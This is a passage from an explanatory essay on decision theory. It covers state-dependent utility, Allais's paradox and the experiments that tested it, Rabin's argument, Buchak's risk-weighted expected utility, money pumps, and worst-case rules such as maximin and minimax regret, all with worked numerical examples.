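| Probability of a busy week | Processor's worth if busy | Processor's worth if quiet | Value of bet on busy | Value of bet on quiet |
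|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 9/10 | 1.67 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and Baccelli (2019) gives the general argument in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose we replace the probabilities p with any others, q, where none of the probabilities is zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by p/q. Every product of a probability and a utility stays the same, and so does every preference. Postulates P3 and P4 exclude some kinds of dependence on the state, but not this one. Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni describes that assumption as a convention that has no effect on choice.

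A second kind of prize may not settle the matter. Baccelli adapts a 1990 example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, in which we would infer different probabilities from bets paid in two currencies because the exchange rate depends on the state. If we inferred a probability of 1/2 from the company's bets for dollars and 3/4 from its bets for processors, we would know that a processor's dollar price varied with the kind of week. We still wouldn't know whether the dollar or the processor was worth the same to the company in every kind of week.

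The problem also affects statistical estimates. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which uses language models as an example, estimates beliefs and utilities from choices made under uncertainty. Such choices can determine expected utilities precisely but give little information for separating the beliefs from the utilities. Choosing a zero and a unit for utility doesn't help separate them.

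The mistake is harmless when the company chooses among processor bets, because the same acts are best under all three descriptions. It does harm when someone uses the probability for another purpose. For example, a manager who inferred a probability of 3/4 from the company's bets would expect too many busy weeks and hire staff accordingly. The descriptions may also differ psychologically, as *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues of representations that yield the same preferences but assign very different degrees of belief.

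One remedy is to ask what the agent would prefer if each state had a given hypothetical probability. Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed that we can recover the agent's actual probabilities from its answers together with its actual preferences. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker 1987) extends their method. Suppose the company says that, if busy and quiet weeks were equally likely, it would give up three processors in a quiet week for one in a busy week. A processor must then be worth three times as much to it in a busy week. If it actually trades at three to one, it considers the two kinds of week equally likely, whereas trading at nine to one would mean it considers a busy week three times as likely as a quiet one.

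This is probably the most useful remedy for an agent that wants to understand its own decisions, since it only has to imagine a different probability. It is less useful to an outside observer, because no actual choice can confirm the answer. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) illustrates how much depends on such extra comparisons. If an agent compares options only within each state, its preferences don't determine its probabilities or its utilities. Even if we knew the probabilities, we could add a different constant to the utilities in each state without changing these preferences.

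Another remedy applies if the agent can influence which state occurs, as the company might by advertising. Its probabilities then vary with the act it chooses, because it will try harder to bring about a busy week if the act delivers processors in one. To represent the same choices with different beliefs, we would have to rescale the utilities differently for each act. We can exclude such rescalings by assuming that the effect of a state on utility doesn't depend on the act. Baccelli proves that this identifies the agent's beliefs if the agent can produce enough different probability assignments and none costs more to produce than another. Advertising costs money, however, so the company doesn't meet the second condition, and the remedy doesn't apply to states that nobody can influence, such as the weather.

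Baccelli also finds that influence over the states isn't always necessary. An agent may consider several probability assignments and judge each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. The probabilities it uses then vary with the act, as they do when an agent has influence, so the same proof can apply. But this agent isn't maximising expected utility, and the probabilities we recover may reflect its caution as well as its beliefs. For an expected-utility maximiser with no influence over the states, choices alone are never enough.

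Other proposals use something besides the agent's choices. We could ask the agent how likely it thinks a busy week is, though economists who want to infer beliefs from behaviour regard that as giving up. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that many probabilities fit the agent's choices and offer an economic reason for selecting one. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) mentions a newer method by Tsakas, which elicits beliefs through a suitable proxy. We could meet Savage's own condition by finding two prizes of different value, each worth the same in every state of the grand world. He admitted that recognising such prizes means taking the grand world "pretty seriously".

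### A guarantee of what?

If the worth of a resource depends on the state, an act can guarantee an amount of one resource without guaranteeing an amount of another. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld give an example with two acts, two states and two currencies. One unit of the second currency is worth half a unit of the first in state 1 and two units in state 2. The entries are losses, so smaller numbers are better.

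| Act | State 1, first currency | State 2, first currency | State 1, second currency | State 2, second currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the first currency, b has a certain loss of 1 and a could lose 2, so an agent that minimises its worst loss chooses b. In the second currency, a has the certain loss and b could lose 2, so the same agent chooses a, even though the acts haven't changed. Dollars and processor-hours would produce the same reversal if an hour cost 50 cents in one state and $2 in the other.

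If we measure payoffs in a different unit, even one whose value varies by state, we can rescale an expected-utility maximiser's probabilities so that its choices stay the same, as in the table for the busy week. A worst-case rule has no probabilities to rescale, so changing the unit can change its choice. Before applying such a rule to hardware, we have to decide how much the hardware is worth in each state, and the agent's choices among bets may not determine that.

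A guarantee also covers only the states that the agent has thought of. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, describes an agent that suspects it has overlooked something. This agent distinguishes between having four processors and an act that promises four processors in every state on its list. It prefers a good consequence to an act that promises it, but prefers the act when the consequence is bad, since something it has overlooked might improve the outcome. A number between 0 and 1 measures its trust in its list. Suppose that utility equals the number of processors, that two processors are neither good nor bad, and that the agent's trust is 0.9. Having four processors is worth 4, but the promise of four is worth only 2 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 3.8. If the agent has the same trust in every promise, this reduction can't change its choice between the promised four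 and the coin toss. But it would keep four processors it already had rather than exchange them for a promise of four.

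## Is it irrational to prefer a sure payoff to a higher expected utility?

Suppose we know the probabilities and agree on what each payoff measures. Taking one sure payoff doesn't show that an agent is breaking the expected-utility rule, because its utility may be concave. We need at least two choices that no single set of utilities can fit. The French economist Maurice Allais found a famous pair and tried them on Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952.

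### Allais's choices on a hundred tickets

The first choice is between Gamble 1, which gives $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2, which gives a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between Gamble 3, which gives an 11% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4, which gives a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Both give nothing otherwise. Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have a fortune for certain. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because its prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is nearly the same.

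Savage pointed out that a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets could produce all four gambles.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 2, and Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 4. On the first eleven tickets, Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 pays the same as Gamble 2. Under P2, outcomes that two acts share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Choosing Gambles 1 and 4 violates P2 but not P3, the other postulate that Baccelli and Hartmann trace to the sure-thing principle.

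No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $2.5 million utility 1, and $500,000 utility x. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires x > 0.1 + 0.89x, so x must be above 10/11. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.1 > 0.11x, so x must be below 10/11.

Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais offered these choices as an argument about "the rational man" and not the "real man". Economists have nonetheless often treated them as evidence that people are not very rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allais also took utility to be a real psychological quantity, which allows a rational person to care about more than its average.

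At first, Savage himself chose Gambles 1 and 4. Then he reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, it would not matter which gamble he had chosen, so he thought only about the first eleven. In both situations, he then had to decide whether to give up an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He decided to keep the gift, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his original answers, but he thought that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any different. The man then realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

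The comparison is less convincing than it looks. The price of the car doesn't affect what a radio is worth, and the buyer would agree once he noticed what he was doing. But someone who chooses as Allais expected can study the whole table and still think that tickets 12 to 100 matter, because they determine whether the $500,000 is certain. A defender of P2 can answer that we will draw only one ticket, so nobody can receive the prizes on two different tickets. Two job offers, by contrast, can make each other less valuable because a person might have both. This is a good answer if the person cares only about the prizes, but it won't persuade someone who cares about a feature of the whole gamble, such as whether it rules out the worst result.

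Savage wrote that anyone who still held both preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing principle, much as Bernoulli had abandoned expected winnings for expected utility. He did not claim to have refuted such a person, so it matters whether people keep both preferences after they have deliberated.

### Do people stand by such choices?

Kenneth MacCrimmon reported the first well-known test in 1968. He gave people decisions likely to make them violate several postulates, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. People in such experiments often do change their answers. But *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) notes that the early studies used small samples, offered weak or no incentives, and often let the experimenter guide the reconsideration. Some people may therefore have changed their answers just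 to be polite.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried a more balanced design in 1974. Subjects who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again. Violations remained the most common pattern, but the study had only 29 subjects and the choices were hypothetical.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 people, paying them according to their choices. At first 41% violated the principle, split about evenly between Allais's choices and the opposite ones. After people read the arguments, the rate was still 41%, but 50 people now made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones. The unchanged rate counts against the idea that explaining the principle is enough to make people accept it. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 53% switched to obeying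 the principle, while 36% of the 87 who read Allais's switched to his choices, so the shift toward Allais's choices doesn't show that his argument was more persuasive.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the rules before asking them about any gambles. Their 110 laboratory subjects saw each rule as a diagram with coloured circles in place of lotteries, and could either let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom was selected by 83% of the subjects, but three quarters of these later violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed them each conflict and let them resolve it or leave it. In the conflicts over independence, subjects changed their gambles to fit the rule 34% of the time, dropped the rule 16% of the time, and left the conflict as it was 47% of the time.

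These figures seem to favour Savage, since people changed their gambles twice as often as they gave up the rule. But Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered an absurd rule as a control, which reversed the conclusion of independence. In an online follow-up with 500 people, those who had accepted independence changed their gambles to fit it in 31% of conflicts. The rate was the same for those who had accepted the absurd rule. Some people may follow any rule they have agreed to, and some may not have understood either rule. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data for each rule separately and found no evidence that people regard violations of independence as mistakes. The tendency to correct gambles came from two other rules, one of which was transitivity.

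Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They left out the absurd rules and displayed the gambles side by side so that subjects could see what they might regret. They tested branch independence, which is close to P2 for known probabilities. Under this rule, if two lotteries give the same payoff with the same probability, changing that payoff in both should not change the choice. Only 40% of their 237 subjects wanted their choices made by this rule, compared with 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Across all four rules they tested, about 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional, and intentional violations also clearly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence.

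"Intentional" here means that a subject violated a rule, had a chance to revise everything, then rejected the rule and violated it again. A subject who never understood the rule could do the same. Still, the later experiments make it hard to believe that nearly everyone would accept P2 after seeing how it applies. People can persist in errors, so the experiments don't prove that those who reject P2 are rational. But by Savage's own standard, those who understand the tickets and still choose Gambles 1 and 4 have no reason to accept his principle, unless there is some further argument for it.

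### Why concave utility cannot explain all caution

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that using concave utility to explain caution about small bets has absurd consequences. This is a problem for defenders of expected utility, who might hope to explain most caution this way, at least outside Allais's examples.

Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. If she maximises expected utility and her utility is a concave function of her wealth, the $100 she might lose must be worth at least as much to her as the $110 she might gain. A dollar at the top of this $210 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. Since she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar to her falls by at least another eleventh each time her wealth rises by $210.

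Let a dollar at her present wealth be worth 1. No gain, however large, can then add more than

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310.

In the other direction, dollars become at least 10% more valuable with each $210 that she loses. A loss of $1,680, which is eight times $210, costs her at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402.

So she must refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining a billion dollars. Rabin's more careful calculation reduces the loss to $1,000.

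Hardly anyone is this cautious about large bets, so people who refuse small ones must have some other reason. They may attach utility to gains and losses instead of total wealth. Savage's theory allows this, because he left open what a consequence is, but the same final fortune may then have different utilities depending on where the person started. Refusing the small bet may also be a mistake. Rabin's result does not exclude this, since it concerns what could explain the refusal, not whether the refusal is rational. Anyone who thinks it is rational, and who attaches utility to total wealth, needs a theory that explains caution by something other than the curve of the utility function.

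### Giving less weight to improvements

Buchak offers such a theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To value an act, we list its possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. We start with the worst, which the agent is sure to get at least, and then add each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. The act's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

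where p₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, and so on. The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p in between, the agent gives improvements less weight than their probability and is cautious.

Take an agent whose utility is exactly the number of goals it achieves, and let r(p) = p². A fair coin toss for ten goals or none is worth

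0 + (1/2)² × (10 − 0) = 2.5,

so the agent prefers four goals for certain, although the coin toss has an expected utility of 5. With this choice of r, the value of any act is the average we would get by trying the act twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. Two coin tosses both land heads a quarter of the time, and a quarter of ten is 2.5.

The same function produces Allais's choices. If $500,000 has a utility of 0.5, Gamble 1 is worth 0.5 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.1² × 0.5, or about 0.495. Gamble 3 is worth about 0.006 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.01. A ticket that raises the chance of at least $500,000 from 99% to a guaranteed 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight, more than nine times the 0.0021 added by a ticket that raises it from 10% to 11%.

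Rabin's problem does not arise either. Suppose a person's utility is linear in money and r(1/2) = 0.47. An even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 is worth −100 + 0.47 × 210 = −1.3, so she refuses it. But an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,200 is worth −1,000 + 0.47 × 2,200 = 34, so she accepts it.

This kind of caution can be hard to distinguish from concave utility. Consider gambles that give n goals with probability p and none otherwise. Buchak's agent, with r(p) = p², values them at p² × n. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number of goals values them at p × √n. Since p² × n is the square of p × √n, the two agents rank all such gambles in the same order, and no standard gamble between none and ten can separate them. Changing the worst case can. Suppose each agent can take six goals for certain or toss a coin for four or ten. Buchak's agent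 values the toss at 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5, so it takes the six. The square-root agent values the toss at 2.58 and six goals at 2.45, so it tosses the coin.

Buchak argues that both agents can be rational. Probabilities and utilities don't determine how an agent should weigh a better minimum against a better chance of doing very well, and an agent that will receive only one of the results need not care most about the average. Her theory still rules out many choices, such as choosing an act that another act stochastically dominates.

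### Can the outcomes absorb the caution?

Richard Pettigrew replied to Buchak in 2015 that we don't need a separate function for attitudes to risk. If an agent cares about the risks it runs, those risks are part of what it gets, so they belong in the description of the outcomes. Someone who draws ticket 1 in Gamble 2 gets nothing after turning down a certain fortune, which may be much worse than getting nothing in Gamble 4, where she would probably have lost anyway.

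On this description, Gambles 2 and 4 no longer give the same outcome on ticket 1, so choosing Gambles 1 and 4 need not violate P2. For these choices to maximize expected utility, the disappointment must lower the utility of getting nothing by more than 10 − 11x, where x is the utility of $500,000 on the earlier scale. If x is 0.9, a drop of slightly more than 0.1 is enough, which is easy to believe. If x is 0.8, the drop must be greater than 1.2, which is more than the whole difference in utility between nothing and $2.5 million.

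The usual objection is that this way of describing outcomes leaves the axioms without content. If we may treat any two outcomes as different whenever the agent's choices require it, no pattern of choices can violate P2. Savage saw this danger and discussed a flier who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing. If the flier needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt serves as advertising, and the theory can explain it. Savage found this kind of explanation less convincing if the flier needs to prove his courage to himself, and he thought that at some point such explanations make the theory a tautology. He doubted that anyone could say exactly where that point lies.

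This approach also has a technical problem. Savage's proof needs a constant act for every consequence, and no constant act can give "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" if part of what makes that consequence bad is that the person might have won. Pettigrew can still say that the agent maximises expected utility, but he can't use Savage's theorem to derive the agent's utilities from its preferences without changing the theorem.

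John Broome suggested in *Weighing Goods* that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. With this restriction, the axioms still rule out some preferences, but people who disagree about whether risk matters will also disagree about which outcomes to distinguish.

A more practical test is to ask what the agent would choose if it would never find out what it had missed. Suppose the woman will immediately forget the lottery and know only how much money she has. If she now prefers Gamble 2 to Gamble 1, she was avoiding disappointment, and Pettigrew's description is right. If she still prefers Gamble 1, Buchak's formula seems a more natural way to represent her. We can write "had run a risk" into the outcome, but this describes the gamble she chose rather than anything that later happens to her. The same applies to an agent that takes four certain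 goals and would feel nothing about losing the coin toss.

### Selling an agent back its own gamble

Even if caution about utility makes sense in a single choice, it may cause trouble over several. Suppose again that a woman prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and in each case would pay $100 to exchange the gamble she likes less for the one she prefers. We will draw a ticket and, before showing it, announce whether it is one of the first eleven. If it is, she must choose between $500,000 for certain and a 10/11 chance of $2.5 million. Suppose first that she would then prefer the $500,000.

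1. She starts with Gamble 3 and pays us $100 to exchange it for Gamble 4.
2. We announce whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets nothing and has lost $100.
3. If it is, she pays another $100 to exchange her 10/11 chance for a certain $500,000, which is what Gamble 3 would have given her.

Whichever ticket we draw, she ends up $100 or $200 poorer than if she had kept Gamble 3. Philosophers call this kind of sequence a money pump.

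If she would prefer the 10/11 chance after the announcement, we start her with Gamble 2 instead, and she pays $100 to swap it for Gamble 1. On tickets 12 to 100 she receives the same $500,000 that Gamble 2 would have given her, and on the first eleven tickets she pays another $100 to get back the chance she gave up. If she is indifferent after the announcement, we can pay her a dollar to switch and still make a profit. Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² can be exploited in this second way, since it values the 10/11 chance at about 0.83 and the certain $500,000 at 0.5.

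The woman in the second sequence can protect herself by looking ahead. If she knows that she will switch back on the first eleven tickets, she can see that her first $100 would buy nothing, and keep Gamble 2. We then make no money from her, but she misses Gamble 1, which she prefers and could have had if she could have relied on herself to keep it. She would also pay us to make no announcement, because she could then exchange Gamble 2 for Gamble 1 and be unable to undo the exchange.

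Expected-utility maximisers never have this reason to avoid free information. Savage showed that a free observation can't lower the best expected utility available to them, since they can always ignore it. He made an exception for knowledge that is painful in itself, such as a patient's knowledge that an illness is fatal. That exception doesn't apply to our announcement, which the woman wants to avoid only because of what she would do afterwards. Wanting to avoid it for that reason seems a more serious problem than losing $100.

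Edward McClennen proposed a solution that he called resolute choice. The woman decides at the start to buy Gamble 1 and keep it whatever we announce, and then she does so. She pays $100 once and gets what she wanted. But if we announce that the ticket is one of the first eleven, she would rather have the 10/11 chance, considering only what can still happen, and it is not obvious why she should keep to her earlier plan.

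According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must, over time, be either inconsistent or non-consequentialist. The resolute chooser accepts that she is non-consequentialist, since her choice depends on the risks she has already run as well as the consequences that are still possible. The economist Mark Machina defended this way of choosing in 1989. Saying that she should ignore tickets 12 to 100 once they are ruled out assumes for later choices what P2 assumes for a single choice, and she has already rejected P2.

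In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues more generally that theorems like Savage's do not prove that an agent that violates their postulates will pursue a strategy that is worse in every state than another available to it. Thornley is mostly concerned with agents that can't compare every pair of options. These agents can avoid such strategies by never choosing an option that they like less than one they turned down earlier. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales similarly rejects the argument that advanced AI systems will act like expected-utility maximisers to avoid being exploited.

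A rule like Thornley's would protect the woman in both sequences if she refused any exchange that left her with less, on every ticket, than something she had already given up. But she would have to remember her earlier options and follow the rule even when tempted to break it. The money pump is therefore a good practical argument for independence if an agent can't keep to its plans. If the agent can, the argument works only if we also assume that past risks should never matter, which is most of what the two sides were arguing about.

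### Does the average win in the long run?

An older argument for expected utility uses the law of large numbers and needs no postulates. The law makes the total from many small independent goals predictable, and the same holds for repeated choices. An agent that repeatedly takes the act with the higher expected utility will therefore almost certainly do better in total.

Suppose the agent faces the four-or-ten choice a hundred times, with a new set of ten equally valuable goals and a new toss each time. The guarantee gives 400 goals altogether. The coin tosses give 500 on average, and they give more than 400 with a probability of about 97%. After a thousand choices, the chance that tossing every time has failed to beat the guarantee is less than one in a billion. (The argument concerns totals that add up. Staking everything again and again is a different matter.)

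Paul Samuelson warned in 1963 against reading too much into this. He had offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must also refuse the hundred. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, he would rather not make the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson thought his colleague had misunderstood the law of large numbers. More bets bring the average result closer to its expected value, but they spread out the total. In the goals example, the standard deviation of the total is 5 for one toss and 50 for a hundred.

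Samuelson's proof leaves open which answer the colleague should change. A hundred of these bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money, so refusing them all would be very strange. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that he should have accepted the single bet. The proof also assumes expected utility, so it is not an objection to Buchak's agent. With r(p) = p², if that agent treats a series of tosses as one act, it prefers the guarantee for up to seven tosses and the coin for eight or more. It values a hundred tosses at about 472 goals, compared with 400 for the guarantee.

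Thoma turns this into an objection to Buchak in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). If a rational agent evaluates the risky choices it makes over its life together, instead of one at a time, the risks largely cancel out, and Buchak's theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility. If the agent evaluates them one at a time, Thoma argues, its caution depends on how it happens to divide up its decisions, so the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

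Two outstanding tosses are enough to produce the effect. Suppose Buchak's agent is already committed to two independent tosses, each for ten goals or none, and doesn't yet know how they will land. The agent values the two together at 6.25 goals. A third toss would raise the value to about 10.31, an increase of 4.06, so the agent should now prefer the third toss to four certain goals. With a hundred tosses outstanding, one more is worth about 4.86 certain goals, close to its expected value of 5.

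Thoma's argument is persuasive about ordinary decisions with modest stakes. An agent that refuses each small gamble on its own gives up something it would value if it considered them together. The argument is weaker when the gambles tend to fail at the same time, or when one choice matters much more than all the others, because gains from the smaller gambles can't make up for a bad result in the large one. If the ten goals are everything the agent will ever pursue, it has no long-run reason to give up the sure four.

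## What do worst-case rules promise, and what do they cost?

Buchak's formula, like expected utility, needs a probability for every state. Around 1950, three writers proposed rules for agents without such probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald suggested maximin, Savage suggested minimax regret, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between the best case and the worst. Each rule gives the agent some protection but also leads to choices that are hard to defend.

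### Three acts and three answers

Suppose the payoffs below are utilities, and an agent must choose one of the three acts without knowing which of two states it is in. The last column shows the expected utility each act would have if the agent assigned state 2 a probability of 0.8.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
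| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Maximin picks A, which always pays 4. Expected utility picks B. An act's regret in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's own payoff. The best payoff in state 1 is 4, so B has a regret of 4 there and C a regret of 1. The best in state 2 is 10, so A has a regret of 6 and C a regret of 2. Minimax regret picks C because its largest regret, 2, is the smallest of the three. With C, the agent gets within 2 of the best available payoff in either state.

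Savage called this shortfall "loss". He disliked the word "regret" because it sounded emotional and suggested that the agent would always find out what it had missed. He claimed little originality for the rule. In the problems that Wald considered typical, the best available payoff in every state is zero, so regret is the payoff with its sign reversed and the two rules agree. Wald gave no argument for maximin and said only that it might appeal to some people.

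Hurwicz's rule values an act at

α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's optimism. Setting α to 0 gives maximin, and setting it to 1 gives maximax. Hurwicz introduced the rule in February 1951 in a three-page note, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, for situations in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. In the table, A is worth 4, B is worth 10α and C is worth 3 + 5α. The agent therefore picks A if α is below 0.2, C if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and B if it is higher.

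An expected-utility maximiser would switch between the acts at the same values, with the probability of state 2 in place of α, but only because state 2 is the best case for both B and C. α is not a probability. Under Hurwicz's rule, an act that paid 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 would be worth as much as B, even to an agent with good reason to expect state 2.

### What maximin ignores

The act (5, 0) pays 5 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Maximin ranks (5, 0) and (1, 0) equally, since each could pay nothing. If both acts pay 6 in state 2 instead, they become (5, 6) and (1, 6), which guarantee 5 and 1, so maximin ranks the first higher. The two acts pay the same amount in state 2 in both cases, so under P2 the change there should not affect their ranking.

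We could break the first tie by rejecting any act that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Savage, following Wald, thought it inexcusable not to do so. But the violation returns with three states. The acts (5, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) tie under maximin, and each is better than the other in one state, so the tie remains. If we change the third payoff of both acts from 0 to 6, their guaranteed payoffs become 1 and 2, so the second ranks higher under maximin.

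Savage's more practical complaint was that maximin can make evidence worthless. A man is about to use a ladder when it occurs to him that it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs him 1. Using the old one gains him 1 if it is sound and costs him 10 if it is defective. Maximin tells him to buy a new one, which is sensible enough so far. But suppose we offer him a free test that is right 95% of the time, whether the ladder is sound or defective. (The states describe only the ladder, so, like Wald, we average over the test's errors within each state.)

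| Policy | Ladder defective | Ladder sound | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new one regardless | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Use the ladder if it passes | −1.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Under maximin, he should still buy a new ladder, because following the test could give an expected payoff below −1, the payoff a new ladder guarantees. This holds as long as a defective ladder has any chance of passing, and even a perfect test would only produce a tie. Under minimax regret, he should follow the test.

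Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann constructed a more extreme example, which Savage discussed. We have watched n tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, p, is unknown. We must now choose a number q between 0 and 1, and we will pay a fine of (1 − q)² if the next toss lands heads and q² if it lands tails. The expected fine is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If we always answer one half, the expected fine is 1/4 whatever p is. If we ever give a different answer after some sequence of tosses, the expected fine is higher when the coin is fair. Maximin therefore requires us to answer one half even after a thousand heads in a row.

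Someone who knew p would answer p and still expect a fine of p(1 − p). Regret leaves out this unavoidable part and counts only (q − p)², so minimax regret does use the tosses. Savage therefore took the example as an objection to maximin, not to his own rule.

### The minimax estimate of a coin's bias

Savage was less comfortable with a second example, which Hodges and Lehmann credited to Herman Rubin. We have to estimate p from x heads in n tosses, and our regret is the square of our error. The ordinary estimate is x/n, whose expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n. Minimax regret instead recommends

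(x + √n/2) / (n + √n),

which is the ordinary estimate after we add √n imaginary tosses, half of them heads. For example, after four heads in four tosses, the ordinary estimate is 1 and the minimax estimate is 5/6. The minimax estimate has the same expected squared error for every p, namely 1/(4(1 + √n)²). This is slightly less than 1/(4n), the largest expected squared error of the ordinary estimate.

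The following figures, computed from these formulas, are for 100,000 tosses.

| True chance of heads | Ordinary estimate's expected squared error, as a percentage of the minimax estimate's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.6% |
| 0.54 | 100.0% |
| 0.6 | 96.6% |
| 0.8 | 64.4% |
| 1 | 0% |

The minimax estimate is better only if p is within about 0.04 of one half, and even then by less than 1%. Savage calculated that an agent should prefer the ordinary estimate unless it is at least 84% sure that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Few people would be that sure about an unfamiliar coin, or about the proportion of voters who support a policy. The example convinced Savage that minimax regret is "at best a rule of thumb".

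His objection is strongest for very large samples. With 100 tosses, the minimax estimate is better whenever p is between 0.29 and 0.71, and for a fair coin the ordinary estimate's expected squared error is 21% larger than the minimax estimate's. Someone who knew little about the coin could reasonably use the minimax estimate in that case, but they would be judging extreme values of p to be unlikely.

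### Chernoff's objection to regret

Now add a fourth act, D, to the opening table. It pays 12 in state 1 and −10 in state 2.

| Act | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 20 | – |

None of our agents would choose D. It has the lowest guaranteed payoff and the largest regret, and its expected utility is −5.6 if state 2 has a probability of 0.8. But adding D raises the best payoff in state 1 from 4 to 12, which adds 8 to every other act's regret in that state. As a result, the minimax regret choice changes from C to A.

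The statistician Herman Chernoff thought it absurd to call one act the best of a set and then, when the set grows, to call a different member of the original set the best. Savage agreed, and compared it to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, we will have a duck instead of a chicken. But he replied that nobody claimed minimax regret picked out the best act. A consistent idea of "best" requires a single ranking of all acts, and an agent whose ranking also obeys the sure-thing principle practically has probabilities. Savage meant minimax regret for cases in which the agent's probabilities are too vague to use. Maximin does supply a single ranking, but that ranking violates the sure-thing principle (P2).

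Savage also described when he would use the rule himself. Suppose a friend recommends a different act, based on long experience or a broker's tip. Savage could answer that his own choice can't lose him more than a certain small amount, while the friend's might lose him many times as much. Even if his own rough probabilities favoured the friend's act, he might not trust them enough to give up that protection. He thought such cases were common in statistics, because cheap observations often make the largest regret small.

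This is a good defence when the largest regret is small, but it doesn't remove the difficulty about D. An agent has to decide which acts count as available before it can calculate any regret, and real decisions rarely come with a complete list of acts. If someone else writes the list, they can change the agent's choice by adding an act that it will never take.

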